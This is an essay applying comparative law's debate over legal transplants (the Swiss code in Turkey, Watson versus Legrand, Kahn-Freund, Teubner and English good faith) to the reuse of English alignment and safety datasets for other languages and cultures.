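# What comparative law's study of legal transplants predicts about reusing alignment datasets across cultures

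## Legal transplants and alignment datasets

Scholars of comparative law, the study of different countries' laws side by side, have argued for about fifty years over what happens when one country adopts another's law. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face a similar problem. They align their models, or train them to behave as people want, with collections of human judgments about which answers are good and which requests a model should refuse. Most of these collections are in English, but developers offer the models to people with other languages and customs. Lawyers and developers therefore both ask whether something made to guide conduct in one society still does the same job in another.

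### The Swiss code in Turkey

A legal transplant is a rule, an institution or a whole code that one legal system adopts from another. The term comes from Alan Watson's 1974 book *Legal Transplants*, according to the American Society of Comparative Law's *Remembering Alan Watson*. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, complains that the metaphor poorly fits the gradual spread of law, and some lawyers prefer to speak of reception, transfer or the circulation of legal models. The society that made the rule is called the source society, and the one that puts it to use is the receiving society.

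In 1926 the Turkish Republic adopted the Swiss Civil Code, along with the first two parts of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which covers contracts and debts. Atamer (2012) writes in *Turkish Civil Code and the Turkish Code of Obligations* that Turkey imported both "almost verbatim" because it lacked the expertise to draft its own codes. The justice minister had studied in French-speaking Switzerland, and Turkish jurists could read the codes in their official French version.

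A rule's function is what it does in practice, and the function of Turkey's marriage rules differed from the text that parliament passed. The code recognised only marriages before a civil official, and the criminal law punished couples who skipped the civil ceremony, but many went on marrying before an imam. The state treated these couples as unmarried and their children as illegitimate, so parliament passed repeated amnesties. *The Impossibility of a Grand Transplant Theory* (Atar, 2007) reports that the amnesties registered 2,739,379 religious marriages and legitimised 10,006,452 children between 1933 and 1991.

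Hardly anyone in Turkey used the Swiss provisions on family foundations. The imported law also required land buyers to record their purchases in a property register, but Turkey did not yet have one, so the courts improvised for decades. As a result, a rule giving ownership to long-standing possessors, which was a minor provision in Switzerland, became far more important in Turkey. Contract law caused no particular trouble, and even charging interest met no resistance.

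Assessments of the transplant's success differ. Aslan (2005), in *Rückfahrkarte* (German for "return ticket"), looks at marriage and suggests that the Swiss family rules remained "dead law". Atamer looks at the codes as a whole and finds that, more than eighty years after the transplant, Swiss and Turkish texts and the practices built on them correspond strongly. Both verdicts can be right, because a code contains many rules and each can keep its function, change it or never acquire one. Graziadei thinks one can rarely say without qualification whether a transplant functions as its supporters hoped or serves as a façade for other arrangements. Scholars still disagree over how often transplants work, although Siems (2026), in *Legal Transplants*, argues that they often do.

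### What the datasets contain and how they train a model

A safety dataset consists of requests labelled harmful or harmless, often with the refusal or answer a model should give. A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer people chose. An item is one example from either kind of dataset, made up of a prompt, any answers and the label.

Item A comes from a safety dataset. It is a request for help building a bomb, and its label is "refuse".

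Item B comes from a preference dataset. A user asks what to tell a brother whose parents oppose his marriage. One answer stresses that the choice is his own. The other advises him to wait and try to persuade his parents. The annotators, whom the developer paid to judge the answers, preferred the first.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example similar to Item B, in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one about healing taking time, and neither group is mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that a mathematical dataset's labels are. Annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

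Safety labels look firmer, and for Item A they surely are, but they are less firm for borderline requests. A good safety dataset also includes harmless requests, because without them a model can over-refuse, declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) automatically built pairs of harmful and harmless requests in dozens of languages by replacing the dangerous phrase in a request with an innocent one. They then asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check the results. The experts accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version of a request still seemed dangerous to them.

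A developer can train a model on Item A by having it imitate a written refusal. Alternatively, the developer can set the refusal beside an answer that complies, mark the refusal as preferred, and treat the item as preference data like any other. Preference data then need some rule for turning choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, r. If A and B are two answers to the same prompt (the letters have nothing to do with the names of the two items), then

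P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, people choose A about 75% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 5.1 and 4.0 predict the same choices as rewards of 1.1 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

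A reward model is trained on preference data to score answers as the annotators would. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. As *Preference Packing* (2026) describes, it trains the language model on the same pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so.

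A reward model fitted to judgments on Item B in one society could be wrong for another. Suppose that three in four annotators in the source society choose the answer about the brother's own choice, which gives a fitted difference of 1.1 in that answer's favour. If only one in four people in a receiving society would choose it, a reward model fitted there would give a difference of −1.1. The imported model would therefore systematically push the language model towards the answer that most people there like less. Pooling equal numbers of judgments from both societies would not fix this. The overall split would be even, so a model that cannot tell the two groups apart would fit a difference of zero and learn nothing about either society's preference.

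The formula also leaves out annotators' reasons. Annotators may have picked the first answer to Item B because they value independence, or because the second one sounded preachy. Zhang and colleagues' preference dataset, Community Alignment, includes written explanations for 44% of its judgments, but a Bradley-Terry fit uses only the choices.

### Five ways to serve another language

Developers seldom start afresh for each language because safety data is scarce in most of them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of them exclusively in English. Most safety alignment methods were developed around English and rely on large annotated datasets. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), such datasets do not exist for most of the world's languages. Creating them is slow and expensive because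 developers must recruit native speakers to write and judge unpleasant material.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 safety resources covering Hausa, Swahili or French. They found no natively written data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A developer who wants a Hausa model to handle a conversation about suicide well must therefore commission new data or reuse data made elsewhere.

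There are broadly five ways to meet a new language's needs.

1. Train in English and rely on cross-lingual transfer, which means that behaviour trained in one language appears in another without training in it. Items A and B stay as they are, and the developer hopes that a Turkish speaker will benefit from them anyway.

2. Translate the items as they stand. The makers of XSafety, a dataset that *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, took 2,800 queries and produced versions in ten languages by machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading. A translated Item B keeps the brother, the parents and the preferred answer. Item A presents an odd practical obstacle, because a well-aligned language model asked to translate a harmful request is likely to refuse.

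3. Re-annotate, which means having local people judge old items afresh. One Swahili dataset in the audit merges three earlier collections and relabels them, for 101,014 labelled posts in all. Those posts were in circulation locally to begin with. With an imported Item B, local annotators would read the two existing answers and might reverse the label, but they could not choose a third answer that nobody had written. Zhang and colleagues stress this limit on all preference data: people can express a preference only between the answers in front of them.

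4. Adapt the items, rewriting them for local conditions. Onuoha and colleagues use the word transcreation for translation with cultural adaptation by native speakers, and their example is RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts with about 1,100 in Swahili. Neuwinger and colleagues automate the step. Their program cuts the harmful phrases out of an English request, translates the remaining template, and fills the holes with organisations, events or groups from the receiving society. An adapted Item B might give the parents a different objection, or have an uncle deliver it.

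5. Collect data natively, with items written locally from the start. The French part of a dataset called Aya Red-teaming has about 900 such prompts, with labels that separate harms recognised everywhere from local ones. For preferences, Community Alignment offers 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, although language models wrote the answers that they compared. Under this approach Item B might never arise, or might arise as a question from the parents.

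A language model can do the translating, adapting or writing that people would otherwise do, so machine-written, or synthetic, data are not a sixth way. The categories also blur in practice. Two of the datasets that Onuoha and colleagues checked had a reputation for native authorship, but their methods sections described items that were machine-translated from English. The auditors counted 25 slices, each the part of a dataset in one language. Thirteen were native, seven translated, three synthetic and two transcreated. The native majority is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the native Hausa and Swahili slices consist of Twitter posts labelled for sentiment, abuse or falsehood. A labelled post can help to train a filter, but unlike an item such as A or B, it contains no request for the model to refuse and no answer for it to learn from.

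### From rules to items

In this comparison, a dataset corresponds to a legal code, and each item in the dataset to a rule. The receiving model and its users correspond to the receiving legal system, with its courts and public. An item's text is its prompt, answers and label, while its function is how training on it changes the answers users get. The comparison has limits, if only because a dataset has no judges to interpret it.

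Item A does its job in Turkey if the model refuses someone who asks in Turkish for help with a bomb and answers someone who asks about a harmless firework display. Item B's function is harder to state. It could be to make the model stress personal choice, or to give people advice that they would recognise as good. In another society, a model that has learned to stress personal choice fulfils the first function but can fail at the second. People in the source society don't need to distinguish the two, because there the same answer does both.

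The legal scholars wrote about statutes, courts and constitutions, not training data. Any prediction about datasets has to be inferred from their work, so it depends on the analogy between laws and datasets as well as on the legal theory. If experiments with language models contradict such a prediction, the analogy may be wrong, and the theory may still be right about law.

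## Watson and Legrand on whether a rule can move

Alan Watson and Pierre Legrand took the most sharply opposed positions in the debate over legal transplants. Watson, a historian of Roman law, thought that legal systems develop mainly by copying one another. Legrand, who teaches law at the Sorbonne, denies that a rule can move between countries. He thinks only the words move, and the receiving society makes a different rule out of them.

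### Watson: lawyers borrow

Watson was teaching in Edinburgh when his *Legal Transplants* appeared in 1974. The comparative lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund had used the transplant metaphor in an article a few months earlier and had remarked on its unpleasant medical associations, according to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*, a German study of transplants as a tool of law reform. The University of Georgia Press, which published the second edition, says the book provoked "both praise and outrage", but Watson remembered mostly silence, along with some extreme disapproval.

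Watson argued against the belief that law grows out of the society it governs. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that one nation's laws would suit another only by a great coincidence. In the nineteenth century, the German jurist Savigny helped popularize the idea that a people's law is organically tied to its character. Ewald (2013), in *Comparative Jurisprudence*, calls such views "mirror theories" because they attribute everything in the law to forces outside it. Watson could not reconcile them with legal history, because peoples have taken so much of their law from one another.

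The examples in *Legal Transplants* range from ancient Near Eastern rules about a goring ox to English law in New Zealand. In one, Visigothic rules on the property of married couples became the general law of the Iberian peninsula, then went with the Spanish to California and from there to other western American states. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, quotes Watson's conclusion that "most changes in most systems are the result of borrowing". Mousourakis's own example is Roman law, which Catholic, Calvinist and Lutheran countries all applied, as did farming regions, trading cities and, later, industrial economies. Many of its rules were already outdated when medieval and modern Europeans adopted them.

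Watson's explanation for this behaviour starts with who makes private law, the law of contracts, property, family and injuries that governs people's dealings with one another. In *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formants*, Watson observes that rulers took little interest in it for most of Western history. They left it to judges and scholars but gave them no power to make law. In *Authority of Law; and Law*, Watson (2003) argues that a judge in this position cannot defend a decision by saying that he likes the result. He has to cite an authority, and if his own system has none, he looks for one abroad. If he finds nothing there either, he may fake an authority or reinterpret an existing one until it fits. In time one foreign system becomes the accepted place to look. Justinian's sixth-century compilation of Roman law had this role, and so later did the French civil code and Andrés Bello's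 Chilean code.

According to Mousourakis, Watson thought that accessibility, habit, chance and prestige decide which rules lawyers borrow. Lawyers can only copy a rule they can find and read. Once they have borrowed from a system, they tend to return to it, even for rules that are not particularly appropriate. Chance matters because a library may happen to own a certain book, or a country's lawyers may happen to have trained abroad. Prestige may lead a lawyer to argue that his country should adopt a rule because it is Roman and Roman law is superior, without comparing it with any alternative. Watson called this transplant bias. He thought that legal scholars were especially prone to it, while judges who borrow often weigh the foreign rule with some care.

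A borrowed rule therefore need not suit its new society. Watson thought that societies tolerate a good deal of law that meets none of their needs, because nobody with the power to change it cares enough to do so. When he wrote that transplanting rules is "socially easy", he meant how readily countries adopt rules and how long they keep them, not whether the rules are good for the people who live under them. He also limited himself mostly to private law in Western countries.

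### The French code and the Torrens register

The French civil code of 1804 has had more imitators than any other modern code. Graziadei describes how it first spread by force, as Napoleon's victories brought it to Belgium, the Netherlands, parts of Germany, and Poland, where the authorities enacted it in French. After Napoleon's fall, most of these countries kept the code or replaced it with a modified version. The Dutch code of 1838 was essentially a translation, and the Italian code of 1865 largely was too. Louisiana had already followed the French code's plan in 1808, though no French army had imposed it. When the countries of Latin America became independent, the French code was practically the only model available apart from the Austrian code of 1811. Haiti, Bolivia and the Dominican Republic reproduced the French code most closely.

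Graziadei attributes much borrowing of this kind to prestige, which he contrasts with domination. A conqueror's influence often ends when his army leaves, whereas people imitate a prestigious model because they want to, and its makers may not know. Other scholars have dismissed prestige as a largely empty idea, and the explanation does become circular if the only sign of a code's prestige is that other countries copied it. Graziadei answers that prestige is a well-known social fact. One of his examples is the influence of German criminal law theory on American scholars in recent decades, which neither force nor money can explain.

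The French code's success supports Watson less than it might seem to. Graziadei's reasons for it are that much of the content was already familiar in Europe, through a shared legal heritage, and that many provisions were loose enough for local lawyers to adapt. Several countries also left out what they did not want, often the articles on marriage and divorce or the rules on mortgages. A believer in mirror theories could say the code lasted because countries took the parts that suited them.

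The Torrens system of land registration is a stranger case. The state keeps a register of who owns each piece of land, and a buyer can rely on the entry instead of tracing a chain of old deeds. Robert Torrens, an Irish emigrant to South Australia, campaigned for the system in the nineteenth century and became the colony's chief land registrar. He had taken over an earlier project by Ulrich Hübbe, a German immigrant who had modelled it on the registers of the Hanseatic cities, but he claimed to have invented the system himself after studying how Lloyd's of London kept track of marine insurance. Legislators elsewhere called their versions Torrens Acts, and Hübbe fell into obscurity. French colonisers later introduced the system in Tunisia, Madagascar, Morocco and West Africa, although nearly all of France registered land quite differently.

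The spread of the register is an excellent example of the chance and reputation Watson describes. A north German practice reached Morocco by way of Australia, under the name of the man who had promoted it. But colonial governments chose it, so its spread is good evidence that officials found it convenient and much weaker evidence that it served Moroccan landowners.

### Legrand: only the words travel

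Legrand begins *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”* (the Portuguese version of his 1997 English article) by asking what a rule is. He accuses Watson of treating rules as bare strings of words. He argues that words without meaning cannot be a rule, so the meaning must be part of the rule.

Legrand accepts that a rule's words carry some meaning before anyone interprets them. But he thinks much of the meaning, perhaps most, comes from the person who applies the rule, who reads it with assumptions formed by a particular upbringing and training. Law school supplies some of these assumptions, but Legrand thinks the process starts far earlier. He describes every English child as already a common lawyer in the making, that is, a lawyer in the tradition of judge-made law that England gave to its colonies. Lawyers in one community share habits of reading that they are hardly aware of, so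 each reader is not free to decide what a rule means. They also argue over rival interpretations, and one often wins because its supporters have more power, even though another would have made just as much sense of the rule.

For Legrand, then, transplanting a rule would mean moving both its words and the meaning its home community gives them. The words are easy to move, but lawyers in the receiving country interpret them through their own assumptions and give them a new meaning. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, quotes Legrand's English wording of the conclusion that a rule's meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". Legrand borrows the writer Eva Hoffman's image that carrying a single word into another language without distortion would require carrying over the whole language around it. Translating a text without changing its meaning would also require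 bringing its audience.

Legrand's thesis is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. He accepts that ideas and wording migrate all the time, and denies only that they can become established elsewhere without changing. He has kept to this position, writing in *Foreign Law, the Comparatist, and Culture* that place is "not a mere backdrop to legal meaning" but an active part of it.

### The exchange

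A passage Watson wrote about Scotland shows how far apart he and Legrand were. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission, a law reform body, had described efforts to unify English and Scottish contract law. Points that had looked like common ground turned out not to be, because the English and Scottish teams approached them with opposed habits of thought. Watson found this too academic. He wrote that businesspeople and practising lawyers in the two countries generally do not notice any difference in habits of thought, though they do notice the different rules, often with irritation. Legrand quotes the passage at length as proof that for Watson a rule is nothing more than its wording. According to Graziadei, English and Scottish contract law still differed significantly in 2006. That does not settle the disagreement, because Watson could attribute the difference to inertia and Legrand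 to habits of thought.

Watson replied angrily, at a meeting in Maastricht in 2000 and afterwards in print. He said that Legrand had caricatured him too grossly for it to be an accident, and that the article contained "no substance, just big words". He also pointed out a misleading quotation. Legrand has Watson describing "continual massive borrowing" of rules, with an ellipsis in the middle, but Watson's phrase continues "and longevity of rules and institutions". Watson had always included institutions, concepts and even the structure of whole codes in what lawyers borrow.

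Watson mostly agreed with Legrand's central point. By his own account, he had believed for years that a rule changes when another country adopts it, and he could hardly imagine anyone thinking otherwise. Mousourakis finds that the 1993 edition of *Legal Transplants*, published four years before Legrand's article, already conceded that even an unaltered rule may have an entirely different impact in its new setting. Watson thought the point banal. A law against possessing cocaine, he wrote, means one thing to a small dealer who sees drugs as his only way out of the ghetto, and other things to a recreational user, the neighbours and the police. If a rule can work so differently within one country, it is not surprising that it also works differently from one country to another.

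Watson concluded, correctly, that he and Legrand were largely at cross-purposes and used "transplant" in different senses. For Watson, a transplant has happened once one society copies another's rules and its law shows the influence. Legrand also requires the original meaning to arrive with the rules, which his account of where meaning comes from makes impossible. The two could therefore agree about what happened in every case, even though Watson's definition makes transplants common everywhere and Legrand's excludes them all.

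Evidence could settle one remaining disagreement. Watson held that sharing a rule makes two legal systems much more alike and may even draw their lawyers' thinking together. According to Mousourakis, Legrand holds that the copy can have no significance as regards the rule in the country it came from. A study could compare how courts in two countries decided similar cases before and after one country copied the other's rule. If the decisions became more alike, that would support Watson, even if the lawyers explained them very differently.

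### Objections to both

Teubner, a legal sociologist with his own theory of how particular rules depend on particular parts of social life, finds Legrand's thesis exciting but doubts that anyone could use it. If every rule reflects a whole culture, scholars have no starting point for tracing how one rule depends on one custom. In Teubner's view, Legrand must also explain why many institutions have moved quickly and smoothly between Western societies. He asks why Legrand sees nearly unbridgeable gaps between the legal cultures of different countries but none between law and politics, or law and business, within a single country. French judges and French bankers may understand a contract quite differently even though they grew up in the same culture.

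Graziadei disputes the premises about language and culture. Several countries enact the same laws in more than one language, so people can in principle express one norm in several. Translation loses something, but people who share a language also misunderstand one another every day, and nobody concludes that they cannot communicate. Cultures are also mixtures of earlier borrowings. Legrand wrote that at best "a meaningless form of words" can move from one jurisdiction to another, but Graziadei replies that this would be true only if cultures were so distinct that the law of one meant nothing in another. Mousourakis makes a similar point and adds that societies often develop similar needs.

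Graziadei nevertheless concedes that words do not fully fix what a law means, that every interpreter influences its meaning, and that the people who use an imported rule decide what sense it will have. Since Watson also grants that transplanted rules change, the disagreement is about how much they change, which neither Watson nor Legrand offers a way to measure.

Mousourakis reports that critics find Watson's theory paradoxical, because if the receiving system decides how a borrowed rule works, it is hard to say in what sense a foreign model is at work there. Teubner adds that some outside pressure usually prompts lawyers to look for a foreign rule, so the explanation cannot leave out society.

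Watson claims that law develops largely by its own logic, without much regard to politics. The American Revolution shows the clearest limit of this claim, which Ewald (1994) tested against that history in *The American Revolution and the Evolution of Law*. By Teubner's account, the history roughly supports Watson on private law but directly contradicts him on public law, which deals with government and its powers. Graziadei's account of the period fits the finding on private law. Many of the new states passed statutes adopting the English common law as it stood on a chosen date, provided that it did not conflict with their constitutions. Americans thus kept using English private law after the war while they rebuilt their government on other principles.

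The split is less damaging than it looks, because Watson's explanation depends on rulers who care little about private law and so leave lawyers free to copy what they like. Lawyers have less of that freedom with a constitution during a revolution, when many people are watching it closely.

### Article 1384 in three countries

Article 1384 of the French code shows what can happen to a rule after other countries copy it. One sentence in its original wording made people liable for damage done by themselves, by those in their charge, and by things in their custody. The drafters seem to have meant the words about things as little more than an introduction to the next two articles, on animals and collapsing buildings.

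French judges later read far more into them. In 1896 the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, held the owner of a tugboat liable for a fatal boiler explosion although nobody had proved him careless. In 1930 it applied the article to a lorry that had injured a girl. France thus acquired a comprehensive system of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on what Graziadei calls an unlikely textual basis. The Dutch and the Italians had copied the French code but never developed such a system from it. Graziadei notes that judges outside France often kept closer to the code's wording than French judges did.

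Watson's *Evolution of Western Private Law* (2001) has a chapter on French delict, the law of wrongful damage, under the heading "Legislation and Jurists", and he would surely look to the jurists to explain this difference. Boilers exploded in Italy and the Netherlands too, so industrial accidents alone cannot explain why French law diverged. French judges who wanted to compensate victims needed a text to cite, and they found one that could support their decisions. The Dutch and Italians had the same words because they had translated a prestigious code, and they kept them for generations without needing them for this purpose. Watson would not be troubled that the countries applied the words differently, because he never expected them to be applied the same way.

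Legrand would deny that the three countries ever shared a rule. After 1930, a French lawyer read the sentence as the foundation of accident law, while an Italian lawyer read a close translation of it as a much more modest provision. Anyone who compared only the texts would have reported agreement where there was none, which is the mistake Legrand accuses Watson of making.

The dates are a problem for Legrand's reading. The Dutch copied the code in 1838 and the Italians in 1865, decades before French courts broadened the sentence to impose strict liability, so the move could not have destroyed that meaning. Legrand can answer that time changes a community of interpreters just as distance does, and he does say that people interpret a rule differently in another period. But then a rule does not survive in its own country either, and one cannot attribute every difference between the source and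 the receiving society to the move. Graziadei remarks that nobody could have predicted the code's course in France any better than abroad. Isolating the effect of the move would require comparing the change abroad with the change in France over the same years, and for Article 1384, France changed more.

### The debate outside English

Watson and Legrand dominate the discussion in English, but other countries have their own. In *The notion of legal transplants beyond the Anglosphere* (2025), Dworniczak, Nowacka and colleagues, including Siems, surveyed publications in French, German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and Turkish. They found different terms for legal transplants and home-grown debates older than the English-language ones. What scholars debate depends on their country's legal history, especially whether it has mostly given law to others or received it. English-language work has had some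 influence, but there is no fully integrated international debate.

Dworniczak and colleagues want scholars to judge transplants more critically and pay more attention to how lawmakers design them beforehand. Watson and Legrand offer little help with design, because Watson thought habit and luck decide much of what lawyers borrow, and Legrand thinks a borrowed rule will turn into something else whatever lawyers do.

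### What each theory predicts about datasets

Applied to alignment data, Watson's theory implies that developers will reuse datasets much as lawyers reuse codes. They will choose data they can download freely, have used before or know to come from a famous laboratory, and they will seldom check first whether the items suit the model's users. The theory also implies that the data will mostly work anyway.

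Watson's prediction about reuse is easy to satisfy, because most safety datasets are in English and low cost would explain their reuse just as well as prestige. It would count against Watson if developers regularly passed over well-known, freely available data in favour of obscure data that had done better in tests with the intended users.

The claim that an imported dataset will work is riskier, and it goes slightly beyond Watson's own view, since he thought societies can live for a long time with rules that do not suit them. A dataset's continued use is therefore no evidence that it works. Someone has to measure whether people in the receiving society get better answers than the same model would have given them without the imported data. If the answers were usually no better, Watson's prediction would fail. Failures on plain cases such as Item A, the request for help with a bomb, would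 damage the prediction more than failures on politically contested items, because Ewald had already found that Watson's theory fails where politics dominates.

Legrand's theory implies that translating an item for another society changes what it trains a model to do. In the source society, the preferred answer to Item B, the question about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage, might be ordinary good advice. Readers elsewhere might take the same answer, faultlessly translated, as a call to defy one's parents, and a model that learns to prefer it could be learning a different lesson. Legrand makes no exception for technical or obvious rules, so his prediction should also cover Item A.

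To test Legrand's view fairly, experimenters would train one copy of a model on the original items and another on a careful translation, then compare how each behaves on new requests in its own language. A difference alone would not confirm his view, because two training runs on the same English data can produce somewhat different models, just as French judges changed Article 1384 within France. The experimenters would need to compare the gap between the copies with the gap between repeated runs on the original. If translation added nothing to the ordinary variation, and local people judged that both copies had learned the same lesson, that would count against Legrand. A larger gap that remained after the experimenters had corrected the translation errors would count in his favour.

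Both predictions could be true, since a translated dataset might teach something new and still be useful. If a model trained on translated data refuses more harmful requests in Turkish, that supports Watson. Testing Legrand's claim also requires checking how the trained model responds to harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

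## Kahn-Freund and Teubner on what a rule is tied to

Watson and Legrand each gave one answer for every rule. Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer and former professor of comparative law at Oxford, and Gunther Teubner both thought that whether a rule can be transplanted depends on the rule, because some rules rely far more than others on the society that made them. Anyone who wants to move a rule therefore has to find out what it relies on.

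### Kidneys and carburettors

Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, places every legal rule on a scale between a kidney transplant, which the patient's body may reject, and a carburettor moved from one car to another, which only has to be fitted properly. He puts international standards for a shipowner's liability near the mechanical end, because the only question is whether lawmakers have fitted them well. He puts rules that distribute the power to make decisions, such as constitutions and court procedure, near the organic end.

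Montesquieu listed many things that tie a law to its home, including climate, soil, religion, trade, customs and the form of government. Kahn-Freund's central claim is that over the next two hundred years most of these lost force while politics gained it. People in industrial countries did similar jobs, lived in similar blocks of flats and watched similar television, but their governments had grown less alike. Some countries were dictatorships and others democracies, and the democracies divided power between ministers, parliaments and courts in many ways. He thought the most important difference in practice was the influence of organised groups. He argued that lawmakers should ask, before copying a foreign rule, how far it owes its existence to a distribution of power their own country does not share, and whether their own unions, employers and churches would accept it.

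Kahn-Freund found that marriage law had spread quickly between countries, though it ought to be hard to transplant. England's divorce reform of 1969 borrowed even some details from Australia and New Zealand, and countries as different as Canada and Japan had come to treat divorce as relief from a failed marriage instead of redress for a spouse's fault. Ireland still banned divorce in its constitution, which Kahn-Freund could explain only by the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

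The English jury did worse. Liberals in nineteenth-century France and Germany imported it, but lawyers there hated it because it upset the usual division of power between judges and barristers. Few people seem to have objected when Germany replaced it with a mixed bench of judges and lay people in 1924, or when France did the same in stages in 1932 and 1941.

### American labour law in Britain

Kahn-Freund gave his paper as a lecture in June 1973. Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 had borrowed heavily from United States law for its rules on collective labour relations (unions, strikes and bargaining). He thought rules of this kind were almost impossible to transplant.

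One reason was that "collective agreement" meant different things in the two countries. In America it was generally a formal written deal for a single plant, in language that a court could interpret. In Britain it was often one stage in a continuing negotiation, and much of it rested on unwritten custom. A law that treated British agreements as contracts therefore gave judges very little to enforce.

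The other reason was constitutional. An American regulatory commission decides which union an employer must recognise, and an American court can find that a strike threatens a national emergency. Kahn-Freund regarded both as political decisions. A British government must answer to Parliament for such decisions, but the Act gave them to a court, which is not politically accountable.

The same Act protected individual workers against unfair dismissal, in a much diluted version of German law. Kahn-Freund expected rules about individual workers to transfer more easily, but he noticed that the British version left out the German remedy of giving workers their jobs back. A British worker who won could claim only money, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that courts do not enforce contracts of employment.

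He predicted that the collective rules would become textbook cases of rejection. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974 but kept the protection against unfair dismissal, which matches the division he had drawn. The forecast is less impressive than it looks, because parts of the Act were already failing when he spoke, and British unions might have fought an equally restrictive law of purely British origin just as hard.

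### Teubner: ties to parts of society

Teubner keeps Kahn-Freund's scale but thinks he overestimated the importance of politics, an understandable mistake during the Cold War. A rule may depend on the economy, technology, medicine or religion and have little to do with politics.

Teubner calls such a tie "coupling." A rule is loosely coupled if law and the rest of society interact only occasionally, when a dispute reaches a court and judges settle it with existing rules. It is tightly coupled if lawyers and people in another field continually shape each other's rules, as when courts build on standard terms that trade associations have drafted.

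A loosely coupled rule is fairly easy to import. Lawyers in the receiving country will still interpret it using their own style of reasoning. Teubner agrees with Legrand that this changes the rule's meaning even when its wording stays the same, but he limits the change to how lawyers understand the rule.

Lawyers reinterpret a tightly coupled rule, and people outside the law also resist it. Parliament can rewrite contract law quickly, but companies respond mainly to costs and profits. If the rule worked at home because companies there behaved in a certain way, it will not have the same effect abroad unless companies there start behaving that way, and a statute can seldom make them do so.

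Teubner therefore prefers "legal irritant" to "legal transplant". A transplanted organ either fails or resumes its old function, but he thinks an imported rule in a tightly coupled field does neither. Lawyers rework the rule to fit their own distinctions. Businesses or families then react to it in ways nobody planned, which causes new disputes, and the courts change the rule again. If the process ever settles, both the rule and its surroundings will have changed. Two countries that adopt the same rule to make their laws more alike can end up with new differences.

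### Good faith crosses the Channel

Teubner's test case is good faith, a principle that roughly requires the parties to a contract to deal honestly and fairly with each other. The German Civil Code of 1900 was a formal piece of work, and judges used its good faith clause to adapt it to the upheavals of the following century. By Teubner's account the clause came to do three jobs:

1. It adds duties that the parties never wrote down, such as duties to share information, protect each other's interests and cooperate.

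2. It limits rights. A party may not use a contractual right abusively, for instance by insisting on it after behaving as if it did not matter.

3. It lets judges rewrite a contract when later events, such as fundamental social changes, have destroyed the original bargain.

Teubner connects these duties to the way German companies did business. They had long relationships with their banks, suppliers and workers, and gave one another a good deal of independence. That much trust made them easy to exploit, and the legal duties of loyalty and disclosure reduced the risk. British companies depended on short-term finance, competed harder with one another and gave their managers more control over a weakly unionised workforce, so they relied less on trust and had much less need for these duties.

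English judges were also hostile to the principle of good faith. In 1992 the House of Lords, then the highest court, called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". A year later the European Union adopted a directive on consumer contracts, which Britain implemented through regulations in 1994. These required English courts to apply the principle they had just rejected, by treating a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it created a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense.

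Teubner predicted that English judges would apply good faith by working from the facts of familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, and would bring in broad principles as they needed them. They would not build a German system of doctrines or rely mainly on abstract distinctions between kinds of contract. He also predicted that good faith would do little to make British companies cooperate, but that courts would use it to forbid excesses, particularly to restrain "private government", the power that organisations hold over the people who depend on them.

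### What the courts did

English courts said little about good faith between businesses until 2013. In *Good Faith; Bad Law?*, the barrister Butler (2026) traces the doctrine from *Yam Seng*, a dispute about the right to sell Manchester United fragrances in Asia. The judge, George Leggatt, held that the contract contained an unwritten duty of good faith, which required honesty and ruled out conduct that reasonable and honest people would find commercially unacceptable. Leggatt thought such a duty belonged especially in "relational" contracts, which depend on close cooperation and trust.

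Over the next two years, two judges declined to find a similar duty and two others found one. One of the successful claims was against a publisher that had secretly downloaded a pilot-training company's material to sell it. Another was against a firm that recovered vehicles for the police and had added one of them to its own fleet.

In 2019 a judge held that the Post Office owed a duty of good faith to the people who ran its branches. He treated relational contracts as a recognised category and listed nine features that help to identify them. The ruling seemed to count against Teubner's prediction that English judges would not rely mainly on the distinction between relational and one-off contracts.

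Other judges soon backed away from the list. Within six months, one warned that the label could mislead, and preferred to ask whether a particular contract obviously included good faith or could not work properly without it. In 2021, as Butler notes, the Supreme Court said that English contract law had never contained a general good faith principle and instead dealt with unfairness piecemeal. A year later the Court of Appeal described the nine features as a "sense check".

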